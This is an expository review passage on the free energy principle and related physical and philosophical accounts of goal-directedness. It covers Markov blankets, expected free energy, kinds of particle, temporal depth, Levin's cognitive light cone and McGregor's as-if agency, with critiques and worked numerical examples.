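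Biehl and colleagues proved that the absence of direct influence between external and internal quantities neither implies a statistical blanket nor follows from one. One of their counterexamples has four quantities (external, sensory, active and internal), and each permitted influence has strength −2/3. The external and internal quantities never affect each other directly. A statistical blanket requires the coefficient linking them in the stationary density to be zero, but it is −12/85, or about −0.14.

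In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested whether a causal boundary produces a Markov blanket in linear systems, where every influence is proportional to its cause. For weak influences, they could solve the equations as a series of ever smaller corrections. If the influences have strength 0.1, the first corrections are about 0.1 and the second about 0.01. With only the first corrections included, the causal boundary did produce a Markov blanket. With the second included, it generally did not, because blanket states that affect both sides leave them correlated, as the pipe does. Some systems, such as those whose influences run in a one-way circle, still had blankets at this level, but they generally lose them when the influences are stronger. Perfectly symmetric systems keep their blankets even then.

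The derivation also requires that no solenoidal motion links the different groups of states, since this would add terms to the drift that are unrelated to free energy. Aguilera and colleagues found that this usually requires symmetry between the groups, so that any influence in one direction has a matching influence in the other. Internal states, by definition, do not directly affect sensory states, so symmetry means that sensory states cannot directly affect internal states either. Biehl and colleagues reach the same result by a different proof. The groups then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, and sensory states can affect internal states only through active states. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the labels still mean anything in such a system. Most animals do not work this way, since light on the retina can affect the brain without first moving a muscle.

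Proponents first replied by narrowing the claim. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) answers Biehl and colleagues by limiting the principle to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others. It concedes that much of the critique is understandable because early versions did not make this limit explicit, but maintains that the counterexamples do not violate the assumptions of the central result. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accept that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. They derive the exact conditions under which it produces one in systems whose stationary density is a bell curve, and leave it to future work to check whether realistic systems meet those conditions.

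Another reply is that Aguilera and colleagues found few blankets because they looked at small systems. Ramstead and colleagues describe a proof that, for a wide class of sparsely coupled systems with random fluctuations, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches one as the number of quantities in the system grows. They add that most physical systems are very large in this sense, since even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules.

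This is a reasonable answer to the objection that blankets are rare. But showing that blankets become more probable as systems grow does not show that a particular organism has one, so it would still be worth measuring the correlations in a model of a real cell. Also, if blankets are so common that a teaspoon of water has one, then having a blanket cannot distinguish things with goals from things without them.

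### From internal states to beliefs

The next premise connects the inside of the blanket with beliefs about the outside. In a small example of this connection, one external, one blanket and one internal quantity each have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and their joint density is a bell curve in three dimensions. Covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, is 0.8 between the external and blanket quantities and 0.4 between the internal and blanket quantities.

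If the blanket is at b, the average external state is 0.8b and the average internal state is 0.4b, so doubling the average internal state gives the average external state. For example, when the blanket is at 1.5, the average internal state is 0.6 and the average external state is 1.2. Proponents call this doubling a **synchronisation map** and say that the average internal state encodes a belief about the outside.

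If the internal covariance is 0 instead of 0.4, the average internal state is zero whatever state the blanket is in. Zero would then have to stand for 1.2 at one time and −0.8 at another, so the map fails. The premise therefore excludes anything whose interior does not respond to its boundary.

It excludes little else. Aguilera and colleagues found that maps of this kind exist in many linear systems, provided there are at least as many internal quantities as blanket ones, and that they do not depend on a Markov blanket. In this example, there is a blanket only if the covariance between the external and internal quantities is exactly 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the covariance is 0.5, there is no blanket, but doubling one average still gives the other. A fixed relation between two averages is therefore quite weak evidence that one thing has beliefs about another.

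Early versions of the argument made a stronger claim. In Friston's 2013 version, the actual internal state, not the average one, encodes the belief. Its central result was a lemma that the motion of internal and active states can always be rewritten as a descent on free energy. Biehl and colleagues found counterexamples to the lemma and showed that it would not establish inference even where it held. The motion is already a descent on surprisal. Since free energy is surprisal plus a divergence, both descriptions can normally be correct only if the slope of the divergence is zero everywhere. Friston concluded that the divergence itself must be zero, but a zero slope implies only that it is constant. Biehl and colleagues constructed cases in which the divergence is arbitrarily large, so the attributed belief can be arbitrarily wrong.

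Ramstead and colleagues largely concede this. They say that the criticism may well undermine the original derivation, that researchers should stop citing the 2013 paper for this point, and that later work has derived the result by other means.

The later derivations use the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, as in the doubling example. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory. The most likely internal state is a function of the blanket state, so anyone who knows the blanket state can calculate it without looking inside. Biehl and colleagues ask why we should say the interior encodes the belief when the blanket contains at least as much information.

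This change makes a large difference in the example. In the version with a blanket, guessing the external state from the blanket gives an average squared error of 0.36, and always guessing zero gives an error of 1. Using twice the *actual* internal state as the guess gives an error of 3.72, because the actual state fluctuates widely about its average and doubling it doubles the fluctuations. Treating the actual internal state as a belief is therefore much worse here than ignoring the evidence. The error would be lower in a system with smaller internal fluctuations, but the map can exist whether or not they are small enough, so this has to be checked empirically.

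### Averages and actual behaviour

Even if the most likely internal state encodes a belief, the argument still needs to connect this to what the system does over time. According to Aguilera and colleagues, that connection rests on a confusion between two rates of change.

In the doubling example, the most likely external state is 0.8 when the blanket is at 1. If the blanket jumps to 1.1, the most likely external state jumps to 0.88. This is the rate of change of an average, which differs from the average rate of change. We find the latter by averaging the drift of the external state over all the occasions when the blanket is at 1. In a symmetric system, the kind that best suits the derivation, this average is zero because the external state is typically already where the blanket's pull balances its own tendency to return to zero. The derivation relates free energy to this average drift, but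 the most likely state keeps moving because the blanket does.

Aguilera and colleagues simulated systems with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active quantity. They compared the actual movement of the most likely external state with the movement it would have if it strictly followed the average drift. The two soon separated, because even very small random fluctuations caused errors to accumulate in the second. To the order of their approximation, the two movements matched only when there were no fluctuations and the agent observed its environment without affecting it. This is a problem for a theory of goals, because an agent that cannot affect its environment cannot pursue a goal.

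Proponents have responded with a weaker claim, that inference appears only on average. They compare this with a standard method in neuroscience, in which researchers present the same stimulus many times and average the brain's responses. The average can show a pattern that no single trial does. Aguilera and colleagues reply with a comparison from evolution. Organisms in a population may on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, but this is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next, which depends on its own history.

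Three replies to the critique concede different amounts. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss the ambiguity about how the most likely state moves, but argue that the critics misinterpret free energy and surprisal, especially their slopes and minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) finds the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He thinks the state-based version is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that a path-based version would do better. Ramstead and colleagues say that the systems in the critique resemble damped springs, which settle at a fixed point and stay there. They agree that the principle reveals nothing interesting about linear random systems of this kind, because the inside of such a system has no changing target to track.

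This last reply is fair to the principle, but it also applies to the tea and the house. Both are linear systems with a fixed most likely state, and they show most clearly how a stationary density can look like a preference. By the proponents' own account, saying that they infer or prefer anything adds nothing to the existing description.

### The move to paths

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give the version based on paths, which assigns probabilities to trajectories instead of states. The surprisal of a trajectory depends on how large the random jolts would have to be to produce it, so the most likely trajectory is the one with no jolts. Physicists call this the path of least action. For tea that starts at 22 degrees, it is a smooth curve that falls to 20.74 after two hours and approaches 20. Friston and colleagues say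 that one can interpret such paths as the preferred trajectories that characterise a system.

This version requires only that the rule of change stay the same over the period of interest, not that there be a stationary density. A growing animal can meet this condition much more easily. The blanket is also easier to obtain. If we know the heating pipe's whole history and not just its present temperature, we know how it heated each flat, and we learn nothing more about one flat by measuring the other. More generally, if no part of the motion depends directly on both internal and external states, and the fluctuations are independent, then the internal and external paths are independent once we know the blanket's path. This version represents a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on at one moment, which is exact for linear systems but accurate only over short periods for others.

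The map is less secure because it requires that two different blanket paths never have the same most likely internal path. Otherwise, that internal path would have to encode two beliefs at once. Friston and colleagues argue that, for nonlinear systems, many maps between spaces of paths have this property. Their argument makes the property plausible for some systems but does not show that a particular bacterium has it. They then include the property in their definition of a particle, their word for any thing to which the principle applies. A system without a suitable map therefore does not count as a particle, so it cannot be a counterexample.

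The **variational free energy lemma** follows from these definitions. For a given blanket path b, let μ* be the most likely internal path. Each internal path μ encodes a belief about external paths η, and we choose the encoding so that μ* encodes the correct belief, p(η | b). The lemma is that μ* minimises free energy.

The proof is short. In this version, the surprisal term covers the internal path as well as the blanket path, so

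F(b, μ) = −ln p(b, μ) + D(belief encoded by μ ‖ p(η | b))

The surprisal for that blanket path is lowest at μ*, because μ* is the most likely internal path. The divergence is zero there because we chose the encoding to make it so. Since both terms are at their minimum at μ*, their sum is too.

The lemma is correct, but its inferential content comes from the choice of encoding. The proof does not require the system to compare a prediction with an observation, or to have any mechanism for correcting a mistaken belief. The lemma also shows where the minimum is, but not that the system reaches it by descending free energy. In the doubling example with the blanket at 1, the most likely internal state is 0.4. If the actual internal state is 0.9, free energy is about ten times as steep as surprisal, so a system that followed the slope of free energy would move towards 0.4 about ten times as fast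 as one that followed the slope of surprisal.

Framing the argument in terms of paths only partly closes the gap between averages and actual behaviour. An actual trajectory follows the most likely one only where random fluctuations are negligible, which Friston and colleagues expect in sufficiently large things. For smaller or noisier things, they say, the most likely path represents the average over many repetitions, so the objection about individual histories still applies. The argument also introduces expected free energy, a quantity used to score courses of action, but this step depends on further assumptions about the kind of particle involved.

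### What the derived preferences are

*A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025), by Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, is a later account that is more open about how much of the result is stipulated. They start with the formula for motion on the slope of surprisal, add the divergence and stipulate that it is zero. They admit that this seems vacuous, and justify it partly by what they call a near-tautology, that a system will be at its average state on average. They think the addition is worthwhile because it lets modellers describe a system's relation to its surroundings as inference, which may be easier to work with than the full equations. They do not claim that the system literally infers anything, and they call the description a useful explanatory fiction.

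In their account, a thing is stable because it persists *as that thing*, whereas we usually say that it persists because it is stable. If it strayed for long into states that are not characteristic of it, it would no longer be the same kind of thing. Their example is a fish out of water, which is in a surprising state for a fish and will not remain a fish for long.

Even if every premise holds, a system prefers one state to another only in the sense that it is in the first more often, or, in the version based on paths, that it takes one route more often than another. Preference in this sense can differ from what we usually mean by a goal. An insomniac is typically awake at three in the morning, so being awake then has lower surprisal for her than being asleep. On the derived account she prefers to be awake, though she badly wants to sleep. A climber may spend ten years preparing for an hour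 on a summit, yet the summit is among the least probable places to find him. The account also implies, as the attractor proposal did, that the thermostat beside the radiator prefers 14 degrees to the 20 on its dial.

A preference for sleep could be derived from the density of a healthy person, who is usually asleep at that hour, but it would no longer follow from how the insomniac herself behaves. Someone has to choose healthy people as the comparison, and the natural reason for choosing them is that sleep is good for her, a judgment the density does not supply.

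The fish example depends on the same unstated choice. Being out of water is surprising relative to the states of living fish, but not especially surprising relative to everything that happens to the matter in a fish, including being caught, eaten and turned into other animals. The mathematics works equally well with a probability density over either set of states. The density for living fish seems right because we already think of a fish as something that can succeed or fail at staying alive, an idea we can't derive from either density.

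The density is also not a part of the system. It summarises what the fish and its surroundings do over many occasions. According to the 2025 account, neither the fish nor any other object needs to encode this model of the whole. The derived preferences therefore do not meet the test for explicit representation, because there is no separate part that one could alter to redirect the behaviour. One can alter the density only by changing the fish, its surroundings or the fluctuations.

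*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it with the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. Experiments cannot refute either principle as a piece of mathematics, but they can test a model that uses a particular density for a particular animal. A biologist building such a model of the frog would have to decide whether the frog's typical observations are of small moving specks or of food, which is the same choice between goals as before.

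## Which scales and dynamical regimes are said to produce goals

The free energy principle, as described so far, does not distinguish a frog from a planet. Both persist and have boundaries, and a modeller can attribute preferences to both. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* raises this difficulty by asking what distinguishes candle flames from concierges. It also calls disingenuous the popular claim that the principle explains how living things resist the second law of thermodynamics (the law that closed systems tend towards disorder). Organisms are not closed systems, and the derivation does not imply that a particle's states are orderly. Proponents have therefore looked for further conditions that distinguish things that seem to plan. Most of these conditions concern which of a thing's parts directly affect which others, and how noisy the thing is, which depends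 partly on its size.

### Kinds of particle

In this literature, a particle can be anything with a Markov blanket, from a molecule to a person. It has internal states μ, and its boundary consists of sensory states s and active states a. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, write its motion, together with that of the external states η, as

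dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise

dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise

The brackets list the states that directly affect each rate of change. Friston and colleagues distinguish kinds of particle by what they remove from these equations.

An *inert* particle has no active states, so nothing inside it can affect the outside, whereas an *active* particle has them. An active particle is *conservative* if the noise in its own states is negligible, even when its surroundings are noisy, and *dissipative* otherwise. A conservative particle is *strange* if its active states do not directly affect its internal states, which means removing *a* from the last line, and *ordinary* if they do.

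| Kind | Condition | What it looks as if it is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | Tracking events outside | A seismograph, which hardly moves the ground |
| Active | Active states that affect the outside | Changing its surroundings as well as tracking them | A bacterium |
| Dissipative | Noticeable noise in its own states | Inferring and acting, but only on average | *E. coli*, which tumbles at random |
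| Conservative | Negligible noise in its own states | Following paths of low expected free energy | A planet |
| Ordinary | Actions directly affect internal states | Inferring what lies outside | A thermostat whose switch warms its own metal strip |
| Strange | Actions affect internal states only through the senses | Inferring its own actions as well | A fish |

Earlier versions of the principle defined particles so that their internal states always encoded beliefs. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require only that a particle have a Markov blanket, and call it *cognitive* if its most likely internal path also encodes the correct belief about the outside. This is an improvement because one can now ask whether a given particle has beliefs in this sense. But the beliefs still come from the same kind of map as before, so a cognitive particle need not contain any mechanism that uses them.

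### Why size matters

Large things can be less noisy than their parts because fluctuations average out. If one quantity fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 independent quantities of the same kind has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.01. Physicists call replacing many small quantities with averages **coarse-graining**. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* uses it to answer the objection that neurons are noisy, because the average activity of thousands of neurons is almost free of noise even though single neurons are noisy. On this view, studying single neurons to understand behaviour is like studying single molecules to understand how fluids flow.

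How much averaging over neurons reduces noise depends on how independent the neurons are. Neurons that share inputs tend to fluctuate together. If the correlation between each pair is only 0.01, the average of 10,000 neurons has a standard deviation about a tenth of a single neuron's. This is ten times the figure for independent neurons, and adding more neurons barely reduces it. A large system may therefore still be noisy, so researchers have to measure its noise rather than infer it from the system's size.

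Low noise does not give a thing goals, though it lets the mathematics describe the thing's individual history and not just an average. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues that in a sufficiently large particle the fluctuations average away and only solenoidal motion remains, which leads to the equations of classical mechanics. Such motion circulates without leading towards more probable states. If a passing star knocks a planet into a new orbit, the planet stays there, as Flint's satellite does, so it lacks the persistence that people look for in goal-directed behaviour.

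A thing can also be subject to little noise and still return to its typical states. If the draughts die down in the house with the thermostat, the stationary density narrows, but the heating and cooling still pull the temperature back from 22 degrees at one degree an hour. The formula for the drift multiplies the strength of the noise by the slope of surprisal, so the pull disappears if the noise shrinks and the slope stays the same, but survives if the slope gets steeper as the noise shrinks. We can't tell which of these happens just from knowing that a particle is conservative.

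Low noise is not necessary for goal-directed behaviour either. Lee and McShea's *E. coli* is a standard example of such behaviour, but its random tumbles make it a poor example of a conservative particle. One could coarse-grain a whole colony until its drift towards food was smooth, but then the colony would be the conservative particle. The single bacterium, which does the swimming, would be as noisy as before.

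### Expected free energy

The argument for conservative particles relies on expected free energy, a score for courses of action. In *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026), it measures how surprising an agent expects its future observations to be under its preferences, and it includes a term for information gain. Lower scores are better:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

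Cost here means surprisal relative to preferred observations. Information gain is the expected change in belief, measured as a divergence.

Suppose the walker thinks the shop is equally likely to be open or shut, and she can take either of two streets. From one she can see the shop's lights, which correctly indicate whether it is open nine times in ten. From the other she sees only a wall. Seeing the lights on or off changes her belief by 0.37 nats, while seeing the wall doesn't change it. If the streets are otherwise equal, the one with the view of the shop scores 0.37 lower. In one common rule, which the 2026 paper also uses, the probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times e⁻ᴳ, where G is its score. With equal priors, she takes the street with the view about 59 per cent of the time. If that street is wetter and this adds 0.5 to its score, the figure falls to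 about 47 per cent.

One can also write the score as risk plus ambiguity. Risk measures how far the expected states of the world diverge from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about observations when the state of the world is known. It is about 0.33 nats for the shop's lights and would be zero if they were perfectly reliable.

A walker who chose streets in this way would be planning. But Friston and colleagues derive the same score for any conservative particle. The main steps are easier to follow if there are only finitely many possible paths, since continuous paths need more care. Let α be the particle's **autonomous path**, meaning the path of its active and internal states together. By the definition of conditional probability,

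−ln p(α) = E[ln p(η, s | α) − ln p(η, s, α)]

where E is the average over the external and sensory paths that can accompany α. Because the particle has no noise of its own, its starting state and its sensory path determine α. This lets us replace p(η, s, α) with p(η, s). For the same reason, the external path and α together determine the sensory path, which lets us replace p(η, s | α) with p(η | α). The result is

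−ln p(α) = E[−ln p(s)] − E[ln p(η | s) − ln p(η | α)]

The first term on the right is expected cost. The second is the information about the outside that the sensory path provides beyond what α provides. So the surprisal of an autonomous path equals its expected free energy, and the most probable paths have the lowest expected free energy.

This also holds for things that do not plan, such as a heavy, well-oiled weathervane in a town where the wind comes from the west on three days in four and from the east on the rest. The vane's sensory state is the pressure on its fin, and its active state is the direction in which it points. If it points west, the pressure must have come from the west, which has a surprisal of 0.29. The pressure reveals nothing about the wind that the vane's direction does not, so the information gain is zero and the expected free energy is 0.29, compared with 1.39 for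 pointing east. One could therefore say that the vane prefers to point west because it expects less surprising gusts that way, even though it is the wind that turns it.

Planners differ from weathervanes partly because they sometimes act to get information, as when a person moves a letter into better light. The information term is supposed to capture this, but it does little for conservative particles, for which Friston and colleagues call the ambiguity term redundant. A strictly conservative particle has no noise between the world and its senses, so there is no ambiguity to avoid and only the risk remains.

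*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* also makes it harder to attribute curiosity to minimising ordinary free energy. Rewriting the planning score as a proper variational free energy makes the uncertainty about future observations appear twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The paper recovers expected free energy by minimising the Bethe free energy instead, under added constraints. If a modeller has to add a constraint to make an agent seek information, the agent's persistence does not explain its curiosity.

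### Strange particles

The internal states of a strange particle are affected by its actions only through its senses. So once we know its sensory path, its most likely internal path is determined, and so is the probability of everything on the other side of the senses. Its own actions are on that side. The map from internal paths to beliefs therefore gives

belief encoded by μ = p(η, a | s)

For an ordinary particle, the corresponding belief is p(η | s, a), which treats the actions as given. A strange particle looks as if it infers its actions because the belief we attribute to it covers a as well as η. For example, if we treat a person's brain as the internal states and her muscles as the active states, the brain has to infer what her arm is doing from her eyes and the stretch receptors in her muscles.

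Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fish that an observer sees searching for food. In their account, the fish believes only that it moves through the water in a fortunate way that brings food to its mouth, and does not know that it is the cause. "Inferring its own actions" therefore means having a belief about what its body does, which doesn't require knowing that it acts.

The condition on its own is also easy to meet. Many old mechanical thermostats contain a small heater that warms the metal strip while the boiler is on, so that the strip breaks the circuit before the room overheats. If the air at the device is the sensory state and the strip is the internal state, the heater gives action a direct effect on the internal state, so the thermostat is ordinary. In a simpler model without the heater, the boiler affects the strip only by warming the room, so the thermostat meets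 the condition for being strange if its noise is negligible. If we instead count the strip's temperature as a sensory state, the model with the heater may be strange too. It would be odd if apparent agency depended on leaving out a part, or on whether an observer classed the strip as sensory.

Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, add *metacognitive* particles, which have beliefs about their own beliefs. In their example, they divide the internal states into a higher and a lower level, and the higher level learns about the lower only through the senses. They compare this to a person who is surprised to find she can no longer taste coffee and starts to wonder what is wrong with her. Adding more levels can give beliefs about beliefs about beliefs.

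In their longer paper, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa place one particle inside another. The inner particle has its own blanket, and its active states can alter the outer particle's beliefs, for instance by making them more or less precise. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare this to attention. They argue that an ordinary fish-like strange particle cannot believe that it causes its actions, because it has beliefs about its actions and the outside but none about its own internal states. The inner particle does have beliefs about those states, so it can also have a belief about how the actions depend on them. They suggest that this belief is the sense of agency.

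This explains what kind of belief a sense of agency would need, but the argument again uses a map to assign the beliefs. Finding out whether any part of an animal uses such a belief to control what it does would require studying its nervous system. In their commentary *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) object that Friston and colleagues use "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They say that systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics differ significantly from systems that can plan for explicitly represented goals. They also complain that the mathematics has to hold only over some "relevant" period of unspecified length. This omission matters a good deal for planning, which can cover the next second or the next year.

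### Temporal depth and Mayr's five senses

The philosopher Davoody Beni and Friston have used this typology to separate kinds of goal-directedness. They start from Ernst Mayr, who had distinguished five things that people call teleological:

- *Teleomatic* processes reach an end because of a law of nature, as a stone does when it falls.
- *Teleonomic* processes owe their direction to a program, as a bird's migration does in Mayr's account.
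- *Adapted features*, such as a stag's antlers, exist because of natural selection, but do not themselves pursue anything.
- *Purposeful behaviour* involves deliberation. Mayr's example was a pride of lionesses that splits up, with some attacking the prey and others cutting off its escape.
- *Cosmic teleology* is the supposed tendency of nature as a whole towards perfection.

Beni and Friston propose **temporal depth** as the criterion for the more advanced kinds of goal-directedness. It is a property of a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce. A temporally deep model covers the future as well as the present, including the results of actions the system might take but has not. On this view, the tea drinker who adds cold milk has an advanced kind of goal-directedness. She wants to avoid the shock of a scalding mouthful,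 and a cautious sip would help her learn how hot the tea is.

They classify the cooling tea itself as teleomatic. It is goal-directed in a basic sense, since it approaches room temperature by a process one can model as negative feedback, but this process requires no expectations. Someone who takes medicine to lower a fever also brings a temperature closer to normal, but by anticipating what the medicine will do.

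Beni and Friston conclude that evolution, like the tea, has a direction without foresight. They admit that one could describe natural selection as predicting which genes will be useful and correcting its errors. But selection works on existing variants, through how they fare now, and does not compare the results of variants that never arose. The weather also fails the test, while animals pass it if they anticipate the consequences of what they do.

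These verdicts are plausible, but the criterion is hard to define precisely. Beni and Friston describe processes without depth as **Markovian**, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. The tea's cooling rate depends on its present temperature, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on futures it has considered. But whether a process is Markovian depends on what we include in its state. Tea at 50 degrees cools faster in a cold cup than in a hot one, so if we measure only the tea, its past temperatures help predict how it will cool. Conversely, if the tea drinker's state includes everything in her brain, it includes her memories and expectations, and her next state may depend on nothing else. Formulations of the free energy principle often start from the assumption that the whole system is Markovian in this way.

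Their use of expected free energy raises a similar problem. In one place they say that some systems minimise only present free energy while others also minimise expected free energy, which suggests that minimising expected free energy is what distinguishes planners. Elsewhere they say that the most likely paths of all conservative particles minimise expected free energy, and that in strange particles this minimisation is also part of the generative model. Only the second statement fits the mathematics, since the weathervane's typical directions also have low expected free energy. The distinction between planners and other systems therefore depends on what it means for a system's own model to include a future.

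If it means only that an observer can write down such a model and that the model fits the behaviour, little prevents someone from writing one for the tea or for evolution, and Beni and Friston have in effect sketched one for evolution. If it means that something in the tea drinker varies with the outcomes she considers and affects which one she brings about, the distinction is real, but then she contains a representation of possible futures. To have an explicitly represented *goal*, she also needs a separable part that stands for the outcome she prefers, so that altering it would make her pursue something else. Modellers who simulate planning by expected free energy usually give the agent such a part, a list of preferred observations that they can edit without changing the rest of the program. These simulations are good models of planning, but they cannot show that goals arise without representation.

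Beni and Friston use "genuine" for want of a better word and accept that asking whether a system is *really* teleonomic may be a red herring. They do not present temporal depth as proof that some purposes are real and others illusory. *Paths of Purposiveness* (Davoody Beni, 2024) argues against dividing goal-directedness into two and looks for a unifying feature in the variational principles of physics and the life sciences, such as the principle of least action. The two positions are compatible if tea and tea drinkers share a mathematical form and differ in what implements it.

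*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets a similar standard, identifying agency with deliberation that uses a model, as in human decisions. It contrasts this with definitions that equate agency with self-maintenance or extend it to thermostats. One physical obstacle to a purely quantum deliberator is that a planner has to copy information about its surroundings into a model, but no process can exactly copy an unknown quantum state. The need for records that can be copied, rather than for low noise, would also place agents above a certain scale.

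### Levin's continuum

The developmental biologist Michael Levin attributes goals to cells, tissues and organs as well as to whole animals, and treats them as nested. A group of cells building a limb works towards a shape that no single cell has, and the larger system changes the options open to each cell. He looks for what controls this process partly in bioelectric networks, the patterns of voltage that cells maintain across their membranes and share with their neighbours.

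Levin compares these different systems by the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal each can pursue, which he calls its **cognitive light cone**. A bacterium might work to improve the chemistry around it over the next few minutes, while a person might work for a law that will protect a distant forest after she is dead. Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of the cone, in which cells stop contributing to an organ and return to pursuing the goals of a single cell.

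Beni and Friston are sympathetic to much of this but think it blurs important differences. They argue that a nested structure is not enough for advanced agency, because every level might lack temporal depth. Their examples are natural selection, at a scale above the organism, and the single cell, at a scale below it. Cells that organise themselves into a tissue may be purposive in some sense, but not in the way a person is.

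Levin's measure concerns the end a system is heading for, and temporal depth concerns how the system gets there. A developing embryo may be heading for a body that it will not have for months, while each of its cells responds only to the signals that reach it now. Its goal is months away, even if nothing in the embryo compares possible futures. Levin's measure is useful for describing development because researchers can apply it without settling whether the embryo represents its final form.

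The light cone measure needs a separate test for whether a system has a goal at all. Over hundreds of thousands of years, the weathering of rock helps to keep the Earth's temperature within a certain range. When the climate warms, rain and rock react faster and remove more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. This process extends over the whole Earth and recovers from large disturbances. If keeping the temperature in that range counted as its goal, its light cone would be bigger than any person's. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt that weathering has a goal.

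### Driven and critical systems

Other proposals concern systems that a steady supply of energy keeps far from equilibrium. The physicist Jeremy England starts from the result that a driven system's path from one arrangement to another is e^(Q/kT) times as probable as its exact reversal with the driving run backwards. Here Q is the heat the system gives off to its surroundings along the path, T is the temperature of those surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant. When Q is 5kT, the ratio is about 148, so changes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo.

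In 2013 England used this relation to find the least entropy a self-replicator must produce each time it copies itself. In units of k, the minimum is ln(g/δ), where g is the rate at which the replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which copies fall apart. If copying is a million times faster than decay, each replication must produce at least 13.8 units.

England later proposed *dissipative adaptation*. Some arrangements of matter absorb energy from a particular source more easily than others. For example, a structure absorbs energy more easily from a vibration at its resonant frequency. The absorbed energy can carry matter over a barrier into a new arrangement, and if the matter then loses that energy as heat, it is unlikely to go back. Over time the matter may come to look designed to fit its energy source. England does not claim that matter always ends up dissipating as much energy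 as possible, since the result also depends on which barriers it can cross.

This may help to explain how complicated structures form without a designer, and it does not assume in advance that a particular attractor exists. It is less helpful for explaining goals. Suppose shaking a tray of beads at one frequency gradually produces a pattern that resonates with it. If a different frequency destroys that pattern and builds another, the beads have done nothing to preserve the first. The frequency determined the pattern, much as the wind determines where the weathervane points. A structure could also absorb energy very well without being able to recover from damage.

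Other researchers have suggested that brains, and perhaps other living systems, operate near a **critical point**, a threshold between two kinds of collective behaviour at which small influences can have large effects. The equation for the house shows roughly how this could affect goal-directed behaviour. As a system approaches certain thresholds, the pull k towards its typical state weakens. Suppose k falls from 0.5 to 0.05. A steady extra warming of 0.1 degrees an hour then raises the average temperature by 2 degrees instead of 0.2. But the house also takes 20 hours instead of 2 to lose about two thirds of a deviation, and the variance of its temperature rises from 0.5 to 5. In this simple case, the system becomes more sensitive but worse at returning to its typical state. Greater sensitivity might help an animal detect a faint smell of food, but it would not by itself make the animal go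 towards the food.

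## As-if goals and beliefs, and why every system has some

The proposals so far start from a system's physics and look for goals in it. In 2017, Simon McGregor, a researcher at the University of Sussex, instead defined **as-if agency** by starting from a theory of rational choice, which prescribes what to do given certain goals and beliefs. If a system affects its surroundings roughly as the theory prescribes for some particular goals and beliefs, it is an as-if agent with respect to that theory and those goals and beliefs.

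The definition does not depend on what is inside the system. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does roughly what a rational agent would do if it wanted the house at 20 and believed that the boiler warmed it. It is therefore an as-if agent for that goal and belief, as is the thermostat with no dial. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, note that some writers class thermostats as agents while others, such as the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, deny that they are truly agents. They think a theory of agency should cover thermostats even if the sceptics are right, because it is still worth explaining in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

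### A success signal that the system cannot see

McGregor and his co-authors make the idea precise with a model in which time passes in steps and there are finitely many possible actions and sensor readings. They assume an observer knows the system's policy, and so knows how it would respond to any sequence of readings, not just the ones it has received. The observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions with new readings. On any step this environment may also give a success signal, which the system cannot detect. The observer may attribute the environment to the system if the system's policy is **optimal** for it, meaning that no other policy has a higher chance of producing at least one success.

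Such an environment combines beliefs with a goal. Suppose the observer imagines a house that warms when the heating is on and cools when it is off, with a small chance of a success each hour that the temperature is near 20. Because the thermostat keeps bringing the temperature back to 20, a success is certain to come eventually, and no policy can do better. The thermostat therefore acts as if it believed it was in such a house and wanted a success.

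The imagined house need not resemble the real one. If someone screwed the thermostat to the wall of a shed with no boiler, its policy would be the same, so the observer could still attribute to it the belief that it is in a heated house. McGregor and colleagues want to allow for this, since an agent can act sensibly on false beliefs. Researchers working on the free energy principle, by contrast, tend to look for a single privileged belief that relates to a system's actual surroundings.

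### Why some attribution always fits

If the imagined environment never gives a success, every policy has the same chance of success, zero, so every policy is optimal. Every policy is also optimal if the environment gives a success immediately, whatever the system does. Every system therefore has at least these attributions. They are trivial and uninformative because they fit all behaviour equally well.

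A stricter requirement is that some environment makes the system's policy the *only* optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that such an environment *specifies* the policy. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they prove that an environment can specify a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves an action to chance.

A random policy is never the only optimal policy. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right. If going left succeeds with probability 0.7 and going right with probability 0.3, tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.5, so always going left is better. If both succeed with probability 0.5, tossing the coin does no better than always choosing one side. The general proof treats any random policy as a weighted mixture of other policies, at least one of which must do at least as well as the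 mixture.

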